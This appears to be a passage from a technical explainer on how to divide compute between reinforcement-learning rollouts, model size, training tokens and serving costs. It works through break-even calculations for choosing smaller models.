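A second version of the formula gives more rollouts when scores vary widely between attempts at the same prompt, and fewer when most of the variation is between prompts.

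Both formulas describe how accurately a sample measures a model's average score, not how fast the model learns. GRPO cannot use one rollout per prompt because it needs several to compare.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to find how best to divide a total budget of rollouts among problems per update, rollouts per problem and updates. With 32 problems per update, the best number of rollouts per problem rose with the budget until it levelled off, at about 512 on problems that the starting model solved 30% to 60% of the time and at a lower number on problems that it almost never solved.

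Tang and colleagues' formula depends only on relative costs, so it doesn't predict this rise. Cheng and colleagues found that extra rollouts made the model more reliable on the easier problems and uncovered rare successes on the hard ones. He and colleagues saw little benefit beyond 8 rollouts, but they used 256 problems per update and always trained for 1,000 updates. Having so many problems in each update may have left less noise for extra rollouts to remove.

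Extra rollouts eventually stopped helping, which is another case of saturation. Cheng and colleagues argue that this is expected with a fixed set of problems, because more computation on the same data can bring only limited gains. To improve further, a developer would need new problems. Their tests used new problems from the same sets, so the best number of rollouts for unseen tasks could be lower.

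### Running costs and model size

The cost of running a finished model enters the calculation in the same way as a set-up cost. Zhao and Ren add the compute for training and for use:

lifetime compute = parameters × (6 × training tokens + 2 × tokens served).

Each extra parameter raises the cost of both training and using the model, while each extra training token raises only the training cost, so heavy use favours a small model. If only training cost mattered, the scaling exponent multiplied by the remaining loss would be equal for parameters and tokens at the best split. When training and use cost the same, this product should be half as large for tokens as for parameters.

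A developer choosing between two equally good models can calculate how much use it takes for the smaller one to pay off:

break-even tokens = extra training compute / compute saved per token served.

Suppose a model with 4 billion parameters needs 1 trillion training tokens to match one with 8 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Training the smaller model takes 9.6 × 10^21 more operations, but serving it takes 8 × 10^9 fewer operations per token, so it uses less compute in total once it has served more than 1.2 trillion tokens.

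Zhao and Ren point out that when demand is uncertain, the model that is cheaper on average may not be the one most likely to be cheaper. Suppose there is a 10% chance of serving 20 trillion tokens and a 90% chance of serving almost none. The average is 2 trillion, which favours the smaller model, but there is a 90% chance that the larger one would cost less.

Letting a model make several attempts at each problem strengthens the case for a small model. Under the scaling laws that Roberts and colleagues fitted, the best ratio is far more than 20 training tokens per parameter when the compute for each token of an answer is fixed.

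The number of training tasks doesn't affect running costs, but buying more tasks can make a smaller model good enough. In the Super-NaturalInstructions experiments, a model with 770 million parameters almost matched one with 3 billion after training on 629 more tasks. Suppose a processor costs $2.50 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At $1,000 a task, the extra tasks cost $629,000, and the smaller model has to serve roughly 80 trillion tokens before its lower running costs make up for that. At He and colleagues' price of $0.18 a task, the extra tasks cost $113, and about 15 billion tokens are enough. Processors usually run less efficiently than assumed here when serving a model, which would lower both token counts.
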